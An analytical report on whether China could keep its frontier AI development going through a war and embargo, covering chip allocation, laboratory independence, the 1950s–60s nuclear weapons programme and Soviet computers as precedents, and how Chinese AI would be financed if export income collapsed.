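Analysts disagree about whether Beijing would want to concentrate its chips on a frontier model. CSIS argues that it will, because one laboratory close to the American level matters more than the national total. It cites the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body set up in 2023, as evidence that Beijing is preparing for this. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads both the commission and the group that directs chip policy. CSIS also suggests that China might hide large clusters inside sites such as aluminum smelters, where their electricity use would not stand out.

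Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, research and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The government's AI Plus program promotes this kind of adoption, and robotics is a major priority of the latest five-year plan. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about general intelligence, but Chan distinguishes their ambitions from the state's.

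The peacetime evidence fits Chan's view better than CSIS's, which rests mainly on what a sensible Chinese planner would do. Beijing is spreading its computing network over eight hubs and opening it to thousands of businesses, and Bloomberg described wider use of AI in health care, transport and city management as one of the goals. But Beijing does concentrate resources when it considers a technology vital, as it has with chips, an effort Chan himself compares to the Manhattan Project. It could do the same for AI models if a war convinced it that they mattered as much.

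If the CSIS view is right, China in wartime would run one or two very large training programs, leaving less computing for everyone else. If Chan is right, most chips would instead run existing models for industry, logistics and the armed forces, and laboratories would be limited to post-training.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to. By the earlier estimate, a program on the scale of Kimi K3 would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 245 days. Those chips equal 25,000 H100e, or only 1.4 percent of the computing capacity inside China. Over the same period, a program ten times as large would take 14 percent, and one a hundred times as large would need more chips than China has. Beijing could therefore keep training models of the present size whichever prediction is right. It would have to choose only if it tried to match much larger American runs.

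The armed forces would want some of the same chips. The Institute for the Study of War describes articles in the military's newspaper about how AI could process data, plan operations and identify targets. Nobody has published an estimate of how much computing this would take. If it took as much as Corvino estimates all of China's business customers use, the armed forces would need 50,000 H100e, less than 3 percent of the stock. Five times as much would be 14 percent. The armed forces could probably take that much without stopping the training of new models, though the public might lose access to some services.

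Military demand could even help the laboratories, because a better model might find more weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems. Kimi K3 was far behind American models at building working cyberattacks, and generals who wanted to close that gap would have a reason to support frontier training. They would have less reason to support progress in other skills, such as writing or office work, so a military program might improve models unevenly.

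Officials would find it harder to allocate new chips. Drones, missiles and radar mostly use older chips made on other production lines, but some military computers would need the same advanced SMIC lines as the Ascend. The draft mobilization law gives military production, but not civilian research, a clear claim to supplies. A laboratory with no military customer could therefore lose its place in the queue for chips even if nobody in Beijing had decided to end its work.

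### Laboratories that grew up outside the state

Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, told a congressional commission that China's mobilization system can requisition public and private resources. But taking over a laboratory's computers would not guarantee good research. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, which has private investors, have succeeded partly by choosing their own methods and hardware.

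Official direction can delay a laboratory's work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the attempt failed and delayed the model. In a war, such pressure would do less damage, because laboratories would need to use Ascends anyway and the software has improved. But officials could still force engineers to accept a deadline or a design that they knew was a mistake.

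MERICS describes a milder form of state direction, in which the government supplies computing and data while companies keep their own teams. It also notes that regulators relaxed their planned rules for generative AI in 2023, probably to help Chinese developers. Under this approach, a wartime government could guarantee DeepSeek and Moonshot power and chips, then judge them by their results. This would preserve some competition, though each company would have less computing than a single merged laboratory.

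Secrecy would probably do more lasting harm than requisition. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights and many of their methods, which lets other Chinese laboratories build on them. If their models became military projects, the armed forces would want to hide the best methods from American companies. Censors could allow sharing among approved Chinese teams, but start-ups and universities outside that group would have to develop for themselves what Moonshot and DeepSeek would otherwise have published.

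## The atomic bomb and satellite programme as a precedent

Chinese leaders cite the atomic bomb and satellite programme as evidence of what the state can do under pressure. In April 2018, shortly after the United States cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Wuhan that China had tightened its belt and built "Two Bombs, One Satellite" under a foreign blockade. He added that it should now give up its illusions and rely on itself for technology. The phrase "Two Bombs, One Satellite" usually refers to the atomic bomb of October 1964, the hydrogen bomb of June 1967 and the satellite of April 1970, though some accounts count guided missiles as one of the two "bombs". If China could do all this alone when it was poor, it might be able to keep its AI advancing through a war now that it is much richer.

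### How China got the bomb

Mao Zedong approved China's nuclear weapons program on January 15, 1955, and for more than four years the Soviet Union supplied much of what it needed. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) count six Soviet agreements covering uranium, nuclear physics, nuclear industry and weapons. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first offered help only for peaceful uses, such as a small research reactor. In October 1957, after Mao had backed him in a power struggle, he also promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb and uranium enrichment equipment.

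This help had limits. Soviet experts could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and Moscow sent R-2 missiles that its own army had retired. It also withheld the diffusion barrier, the porous material that separates the two kinds of uranium in an enrichment plant.

In 1956 hundreds of Chinese scientists and officials, with Soviet advisers, wrote a twelve-year plan to bring the country's most urgent scientific fields close to the level of the leading powers. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang, 2010) lists the plan's top priorities as semiconductors and computers, along with nuclear energy, rockets, radio electronics, automation and aircraft.

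Relations with Moscow soured in 1958, when China shelled a Taiwan-held island without consulting its ally. Khrushchev withheld the model bomb in June 1959, when construction of many of the program's main facilities was at its peak, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). By August 23, 1960, every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home. Moscow had promised to help build 30 nuclear plants and other industrial projects. That September, nine were complete and nine others had shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

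Chinese engineers had to finish the enrichment plant at Lanzhou themselves after the Soviet installers left in July 1960. By January 1964, it had produced enough uranium for a bomb. In the autumn of 1963, Foreign Minister Chen Yi was still telling Japanese reporters that even a crude test was "several years" away, but that China would go on "at the risk of losing our pants", according to Time's *Red China*. The test took place about a year later, on October 16, 1964.

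The hydrogen bomb is better evidence for self-reliance. China tested one on June 17, 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb and almost seven years after the last Soviet adviser left. The United States took more than seven years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, though it first had to find out whether such a weapon would work. China's first satellite reached orbit on April 24, 1970.

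### Who did the work, and what it cost

Marshal Nie Rongzhen, a vice premier, ran the weapons work through a commission that could draw scientists, factories and materials from many ministries to work on a single problem. Planners called this method *gong guan*, or "storming strategic passes". By 1966 the defense bureau of the Chinese Academy of Sciences controlled 47 institutes and 11,328 scientists and engineers, 46 percent of the academy's total, according to Wang. Official priority did not always bring funding. The 200 million yuan the academy was waiting for in 1958 to fund its satellite did not arrive until an administrator married to one of Mao's secretaries used her connections.

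Many of the leading scientists had trained abroad. Wang cites an estimate that 2,000 scientists returned to China between 1949 and 1956. Deng Jiaxian, a chief designer of the atomic bomb, had a doctorate from Purdue University. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had been a prominent rocket scientist in the United States until the government detained him as a suspected communist. At least 18 of the 23 scientists whom Beijing honored for the program in 1999 had studied abroad.

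The bomb programme's cost is uncertain. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, Barnett (1966) estimated it at $2.5 billion for 1957 to 1964 by pricing each facility at American costs. Other estimates of the time ranged from $250 million to perhaps $6.8 billion. Barnett's figure is probably too high, because he assumed that China had used a second enrichment method alongside the Lanzhou plant. On the output figures he cites, $2.5 billion was about 0.7 percent of what China produced in those eight years. The same money would have bought 38 fertilizer plants, which could have made 14 million tons a year, more than four times China's output in 1964.

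Even a small share of output was a severe burden in those years. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialize rapidly, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In 1960 grain ran short in the largest cities and in the nuclear test areas. According to the historians Teiwes and Sun, Premier Zhou Enlai asked Anhui province to send them grain, even though Anhui was itself badly hit.

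Some leaders wanted to stop the program, but Nie argued successfully for continuing. In July 1961, with the economy still in crisis, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* gave the bomb ministry 86 senior scientists and engineers from other organizations. The ministry also received several established factories, a team of shaft miners from the coal industry, about 30 senior doctors and a large sanatorium, and all its freight traveled as military cargo.

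### The argument from analogy

Xi's precedent supports a conclusion about wartime AI only with some extra steps:

1. China built nuclear weapons and a satellite while it was poor and isolated.
2. It succeeded because the state concentrated people and resources on them.
3. Frontier AI resembles those projects in the ways that made concentration work.
4. China could therefore keep its AI advancing under a blockade by the same means.

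Historians disagree about the role isolation played. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six Soviet agreements. The standard history is *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) by John Lewis and Xue Litai. According to its Publishers Weekly review, Soviet help was critical at first, but the Chinese did most of the work without foreign help. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that the split with Moscow put the programme on a successful path it probably would not have found while relying on Soviet help.

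The last claim is the hardest to believe in full, because engineers who had not mastered a Soviet process often had to restart a project from the beginning, which must have caused delays. In *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology (Abridged)* (1960), Nie hoped that the Soviet "stranglehold" would spur Chinese science. But he also thought that importing whole plants in the 1950s had helped China master technology quickly, and he wanted to gather more research from capitalist countries. "Independence and self-reliance does not at all imply that we will isolate ourselves," he wrote.

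The third step, that AI is like the bomb, depends on four likenesses.

The bomb programme had a fixed goal, since a bomb of 1940s design could still destroy a city in 1964, whatever newer weapons the Americans had. An AI model, by contrast, loses much of its value when a rival has a better one. A guest on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* estimated that Nvidia's best chip had about four times the performance of Huawei's, and that the gap would reach 26 times in 2027 if both companies followed their published plans. Like the bomb designers, Chinese laboratories know what is possible, but that helps them match last year's American model rather than the current one.

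Mao settled for a small nuclear arsenal because he could not hope to match the superpowers. He compared the attempt to "a beggar competing with a king over treasures", according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). A few bombs could still deter an attack, but serving China's present AI users takes hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The precedent fits a single training programme on the scale of Kimi K3 a little better, since Huawei can already make in a year enough chips for one.

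The closest similarity is that China already has foreign equipment in place. When the Soviet experts left, it had a working reactor, partly built plants and about 260 people with experience of nuclear engineering from Soviet projects. It now has ASML's lithography machines and Nvidia's chips. China is better placed than in 1960 in one respect, because its chip factories already work and the Lanzhou plant did not. But Lanzhou also shows how long it can take to finish another country's plant without its builders. A new production line that took three and a half years would not be ready before a three-year war ended. The bomb makers also had uranium from Chinese mines, whereas SMIC needs Japanese photoresist, which expires within months, for the finest layers of its chips.

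A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the refusal to send the model bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop China and left Moscow without leverage. Opponents of American chip controls make a similar argument.

In 1961 the bomb ministry had first claim on resources and could take factories and doctors from other ministries during a famine. AI laboratories have no such priority in peacetime, and in a war they would compete with makers of missiles and drones. The leadership could give them priority by decree, and it would have many more resources to allocate than in 1961. However, the nuclear industry hardly had to serve civilians. BICC, a German peace research institute, estimates that civilian production made up no more than 5 percent of the industry's output even in the late 1970s. Chinese AI companies have millions of users and business customers, whom the state would have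 to cut off or keep supplying.

### Chinese chips and Soviet computers

Other technologies did much worse in isolation. China's semiconductor industry was included in the 1956 plan, had its own scientists back from abroad, and began well. Researchers made a transistor in 1956 and an integrated circuit in 1965, about seven years after the first American one. Then the country fell far behind. In 1977 the physicist Wang Shouwu told Deng Xiaoping, who soon became China's leader, that the country's more than 600 semiconductor factories together made a tenth as many integrated circuits in a year as one large Japanese factory made in a month.

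Politics was partly to blame. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, radicals attacked 131 of the academy's 170 senior scientists in the Beijing area. Zhou and Nie put the weapons institutes under military control to protect them, but in June 1968 attackers still beat to death Yao Tongbin, who directed work on materials for the space program. Zhou then ordered armed guards for several hundred scientists and engineers.

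But chips would probably have been harder than bombs even in calmer times. The number of components on a leading chip was doubling every year or two, so a factory that mastered one generation was soon out of date. Chipmakers also learn to raise yields by making the same product in enormous numbers, which hundreds of small factories could not do. China could make small batches for missiles, where price hardly mattered, but not cheap chips in bulk.

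The Soviet Union had no Cultural Revolution, and it had excellent mathematicians. Its BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, was a capable computer of Soviet design. But different ministries built computers that could not run one another's programs, and software was scarce. In December 1967 the government decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360, released in 1964, so that Soviet users could run the many programs written for it. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the next generation, the System/370.

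Copying gave Soviet users software they could not have written quickly themselves, but it tied their engineers to designs that were years old. Specialists still argue about whether copying was a mistake, because Soviet factories made poor circuits and disk drives, which might have held back a native design just as much. In the same years, the Soviet Union built as many nuclear weapons as the United States and sent probes to Venus.

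| Project | Goal | Number needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nuclear weapons, 1955–67 | fixed | a few | success |
| Chinese satellite, 1958–70 | fixed | one | success |
| Chinese chips, 1956–77 | moving | millions | far behind |
| Soviet computers from 1967 | moving | thousands | usable, but years behind |

The nature of the goal and the number of devices explain the pattern better than official priority or protection from the purges, although there are only four cases and the two factors occur together in all of them. Official priority does not explain the pattern well because the 1956 plan favored chips too. Protection from the purges explains part of the difference within China but none of the Soviet case.

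On this comparison, keeping today's models running during a war is most like building the bomb. The goal is fixed, and China already has most of the chips. Matching the American frontier is more like making chips in the 1960s. A laboratory that kept improving its models at its own pace might end up like the Soviet computer makers, with useful products that were years out of date.

### The precedent in today's debate

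In 2024, Zhang Yunquan called for teams like those of the bomb program to work on AI chips as well as models. Officials use the term "new-style whole-of-nation system" for the general approach, in which the state unites companies, universities and its own laboratories around a national goal. According to MERICS, the Peng Cheng Laboratory uses the term for its own work.

Some of the doubts come from inside the government. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, warned local governments in the party journal *Qiushi* against "blind and disorderly" construction of computing centers. MERICS fears that rival agencies will waste money on overlapping projects, as they have with earlier infrastructure. It also doubts that companies will stop competing and share their resources, whereas Nie's scientists worked for the state and did not have to compete for customers.

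American Affairs (2026) is far more optimistic about Chinese chipmaking equipment, and expects it to have a dramatic effect on the world's technology industry by 2030. But the industry it describes is organised very differently from Nie's commission. Huawei leads one network of thousands of companies, the older toolmakers form another, and the two compete for money and influence. Their rivalry wastes some effort, but it also gives chipmakers a choice of machines. That choice matters more for chips, which must be made by the million, than it did for the bomb.

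## Paying for AI when export income collapses

The state budget paid for Nie's institutes, but Chinese AI companies now get most of their money from advertisers, online shoppers, banks and investors. A war would hurt all of them. The financial half of Premise 7 is therefore that the state could not afford to replace the lost money.

### Who pays for Chinese AI now

Chinese companies will invest about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. The American figure is around $800 billion. ByteDance was considering $70 billion of capital spending this year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026).

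The large internet companies pay for much of this with income from advertising and online retail, but they have little cash to spare. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, meaning the money left from their operations after investments, was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Alibaba does not expect its own to turn positive until the second half of 2028, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. ByteDance is in better shape. It made a profit of $20 billion in the first half of the year, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, and was also lining up a $29.6 billion bank loan, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026).

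The smaller laboratories depend on investors. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July. Market participants told Caixin that DeepSeek took outside money for the first time that month, in a round that valued it at about 300 billion yuan and excluded foreign investors (*China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*). Investors were just as keen on memory chipmakers, and Cunningham reported that CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading.

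State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. In chips and servers, state-backed investors supply 47 percent and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14 percent. Some state money is hard to see. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of which appears on its share register. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had also cut power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips.

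### What the companies earn

The AI business itself brings in much less than it costs. Epoch AI's October estimate that six leading Chinese companies earn a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined rests on annualized figures that appear in a summary by 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*:

| Company | AI revenue, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
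| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | about 1 |
| DeepSeek | about 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |

The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of model access, so they leave out much of the companies' AI revenue from cloud computing and advertising. The DeepSeek figure is also uncertain, and Rhodium Group's estimate is half as high.

One reason for the low revenue is that anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. When GLM 5.3 Flash came out in August, its developer, Zhipu AI, had 88 percent of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twenty days later, 26 competitors were selling the model there and Zhipu's share was 22 percent. Moonshot has tried to get round this by seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting Kimi K3, but a war would end any such income.

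American laboratories don't cover their costs either. OpenAI and Anthropic earn $105 billion, equal to about 13 percent of this year's American data center investment, while the six Chinese companies earn $11 billion, about 8 percent of China's. Both industries need outside money to keep growing, and in a war the important difference would be where each could get it.

### How large the economic shock might be

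China's exports of goods are worth about a fifth of its output. Because some of that value comes from imported parts, losing every export would directly reduce output by less than a fifth, though workers and suppliers who lost income would then spend less too. Some of the recent growth in exports comes from AI itself. Bloomberg Economics found that the hardware exports supporting China's growth this year depend on American data center construction, according to *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026). A war would end those exports immediately.

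In the best-known estimate of the total damage, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a US-China war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. China's output would fall by 11 percent, America's by 6.6 percent, Japan's by 14.7 percent and South Korea's by 23 percent.

The model adds up three kinds of damage:

1. **Chips.** Factories that need chips cut production in line with the shortage. The shortfall is 30 percent in China. Elsewhere, output falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and 65 percent in other industries that use chips.
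2. **Trade.** The United States and China stop trading altogether. American allies and China put 50 percent tariffs on each other, and fighting disrupts ports in East and Southeast Asia. If an industry loses both chips and customers, the model counts only the larger loss.
3. **Finance.** Uncertainty in the markets jumps about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The estimate for China is probably too low for a war with a distant blockade and a full embargo. The model uses tariffs of 50 percent, which would leave some trade with Japan and Europe, and it does not include a cutoff of China's seaborne oil. On the other hand, it also leaves out the extra military spending that would keep some Chinese factories busy.

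Epoch AI found that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the United States. The study traces chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, so it includes factories that use chips only indirectly, through parts they buy. The result is a ratio, so it measures only relative exposure, not how far either economy would fall.

The damage in Bloomberg's scenario is only 1.7 times as large for China as for the United States. This may be because Bloomberg assumes China would keep its own older types of chip for its factories instead of exporting them. Bloomberg's scenario also includes financial losses, which would hit the United States hard. China suffers more than the United States in both studies.

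### Money and real resources

China's government could still pay for AI if output fell, because it borrows in yuan, owns the largest banks and restricts how much money people can move abroad. The finance ministry could fund a laboratory in wartime by selling bonds to state banks, and the central bank could lend those banks whatever they needed to buy the bonds. The laboratory would pay its engineers and its power company in yuan, and most of that money would stay in China. Regulators already steer bank loans to technology companies through informal instructions, and they plan to have state investors buy shares when prices swing too much, according to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*.

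Exports matter mainly because they earn the foreign currency China needs to pay for imports. If Japan bans the sale of photoresist to SMIC, having more dollars won't help SMIC buy it. By cutting off imports, the embargo would therefore also remove much of China's need for export income.

China can pay in yuan for anything it makes itself, but spending more would not quickly increase the supply. Doubling Huawei's budget would not double the number of good memory stacks that CXMT gets from a wafer. A bigger budget could help Huawei outbid phone makers for production lines, though the government could also reassign those lines by decree. A slump would free electricity and construction workers, but few laid-off factory workers could program Huawei's Ascend chips.

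China would still need foreign currency for trade that continued, such as buying oil from Russia or chips from smugglers. Buying an extra 1.4 million barrels of oil a day by land at $100 a barrel would cost $51 billion a year. Smuggling in 50,000 accelerators at $50,000 each would cost $2.5 billion. China has more than $3 trillion of foreign reserves, but the United States and its allies could freeze most of what it holds in their currencies, as they did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. China would still have its gold, and Russia already accepts yuan for much of its oil.

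### What wartime AI would cost

The present 932 billion yuan a year is the wrong starting point for a wartime budget, because part of it buys foreign chips that an embargo would stop. A better one is the cost of what China could still get:

- A year's output of Ascend 950s at recent prices costs about 140 billion yuan.
- Running all the accelerators in China takes about 43 TWh a year with cooling. At an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that is 22 billion yuan.
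- If the laboratories and data centers employ 50,000 specialists at 1 million yuan each, they cost 50 billion yuan.

The total is 212 billion yuan. The table compares it with China's output of about 140 trillion yuan in 2025 and the government's main budget of about 29 trillion. The table assumes the budget shrinks by the same percentage as output. The 25 percent fall is a severe case, a little worse than Bloomberg's estimate for South Korea.

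| | Before the war | Output falls 11% | Output falls 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI investment, share of output | 0.67% | 0.75% | 0.89% |
| Present AI investment, share of budget | 3.2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Wartime AI bill, share of output | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| Wartime AI bill, share of budget | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

New buildings and networks would add to the cost, but even if they doubled it, AI would take about 2 percent of the budget in the severe case. A single program on the scale of Kimi K3 would cost less. Its 50,000 Ascend 950DTs cost 12.5 billion yuan, or about 0.01 percent of output. China could easily afford to keep running its present models and to train new ones of similar size.

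Matching American spending of $800 billion would take about 5.4 trillion yuan, more than a fifth of the government's budget after that budget had fallen 11 percent. But China could not spend that much on AI during an embargo, because there would not be enough chips to buy.

### Inflation, bad debts and falling profits

If the government prints money to pay for weapons, idle workers and bankrupt exporters while food and fuel are scarce, prices will rise. Price controls and rationing can hide this inflation for a time, but they lead to queues and black markets. AI spending would add little to inflation because it is so small compared with the other expenses. But high inflation might force the government to reduce spending everywhere, and a laboratory without a military customer would be easy to cut.

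**Bad debts** would build up as exporters stopped repaying their loans. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* explains that Chinese banks often extend weak loans rather than write them off, because write-offs would reduce the profits they rely on for capital. They could do the same in a war, but credit would then keep going to companies with no future. That would be a serious problem over ten years but is probably bearable over three.

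**Falling profits** at the internet companies are a more immediate threat to AI. Chinese cloud giants earn 90 to 95 percent of their revenue at home, according to Goldman Sachs, cited in Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. They would lose little directly when foreign trade stopped, but export workers who lost their jobs would buy less from them. Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce revenue already fell 5 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

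ByteDance has much more to lose abroad. It earns more than 30 percent of its revenue there, mostly from TikTok, and its profit margin is about 16.7 percent, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was therefore about $120 billion. At least $36 billion of that came from abroad, nearly twice its total profit. Losing TikTok's foreign business would remove some costs, but it would probably also remove most of the cash ByteDance now puts into AI. ByteDance would also lose lenders such as Citigroup and JPMorgan, which coordinated its latest loan.

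The stock market could hardly make up for this. According to Rhodium Group, investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its yearly revenue and Moonshot at about 50 times, and few would pay such prices during a war. Local governments would also struggle to invest, since their venture funds draw on taxes and land sales. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* found that local governments created an average of 238 such funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only 115 a year afterward, partly because the economy had slowed.

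The central government would therefore have to pay for much of the industry. It could clearly afford to, but Rhodium Group expects even more aggressive state investment to go mainly to chips rather than to frontier laboratories. DeepSeek and Moonshot might get chips from a state program and still have trouble paying their staff. Beijing could fix this at little cost if a senior official noticed the problem in time.

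The armed forces and food and fuel programs would also compete for money. They would harm AI development more by claiming resources that money can't quickly replace, such as engineers and advanced production lines.

American AI companies would also have trouble raising money. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had a combined free cash flow of only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $191 billion in all of 2025, and they borrowed $163 billion. Bloomberg Economics warns that a market crash and a slump in investment could make American losses worse than its model predicts. Washington can't direct its banks as easily as Beijing can, though it could lend to the companies itself. A financial crisis that slowed American laboratories would do more to keep China from falling further behind than any government spending Beijing could manage.

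### Russia since 2022

Russia's experience is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of collapse. In April 2022 the World Bank predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 11.2 percent that year, almost the same as Bloomberg's figure for China. It shrank by a little over 1 percent, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending.

In 2022 the Russian government also exempted approved IT firms from profit tax for three years and spared many of their staff from mobilization. Perhaps 100,000 IT specialists still left the country that year. Despite these departures, Sberbank, the largest state-controlled bank, launched a chatbot called GigaChat in April 2023 and has kept developing new models.

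A shortage of chips held Russian AI back more than a shortage of money did. TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers in 2022, and no Russian factory could make them. Laboratories had to get Nvidia chips through middlemen, and their models remained well behind American and Chinese ones. But the war economy also made it hard for private companies without state orders or subsidized loans to invest. To fight inflation, the central bank raised its main interest rate to 21 percent in October 2024.

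The comparison with Russia understates how hard it would be for China to pay for and obtain imports under a blockade. Russia kept exporting oil and gas, and high prices gave it a record trade surplus in 2022. It could spend that money on machine tools, electronics and cars from China. A blockaded China would lose most of its exports, and no neutral country could supply it on the scale that China supplied Russia.

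In other ways China would be better off than Russia. Its economy is several times larger, it already makes its own accelerators, and it has tighter control over who leaves and how much money they take with them. Russia shows that a government can keep paying its programmers through years of sanctions, but the Russian state had no advanced chipmaker like SMIC to support, because the country's factories make only older chips.
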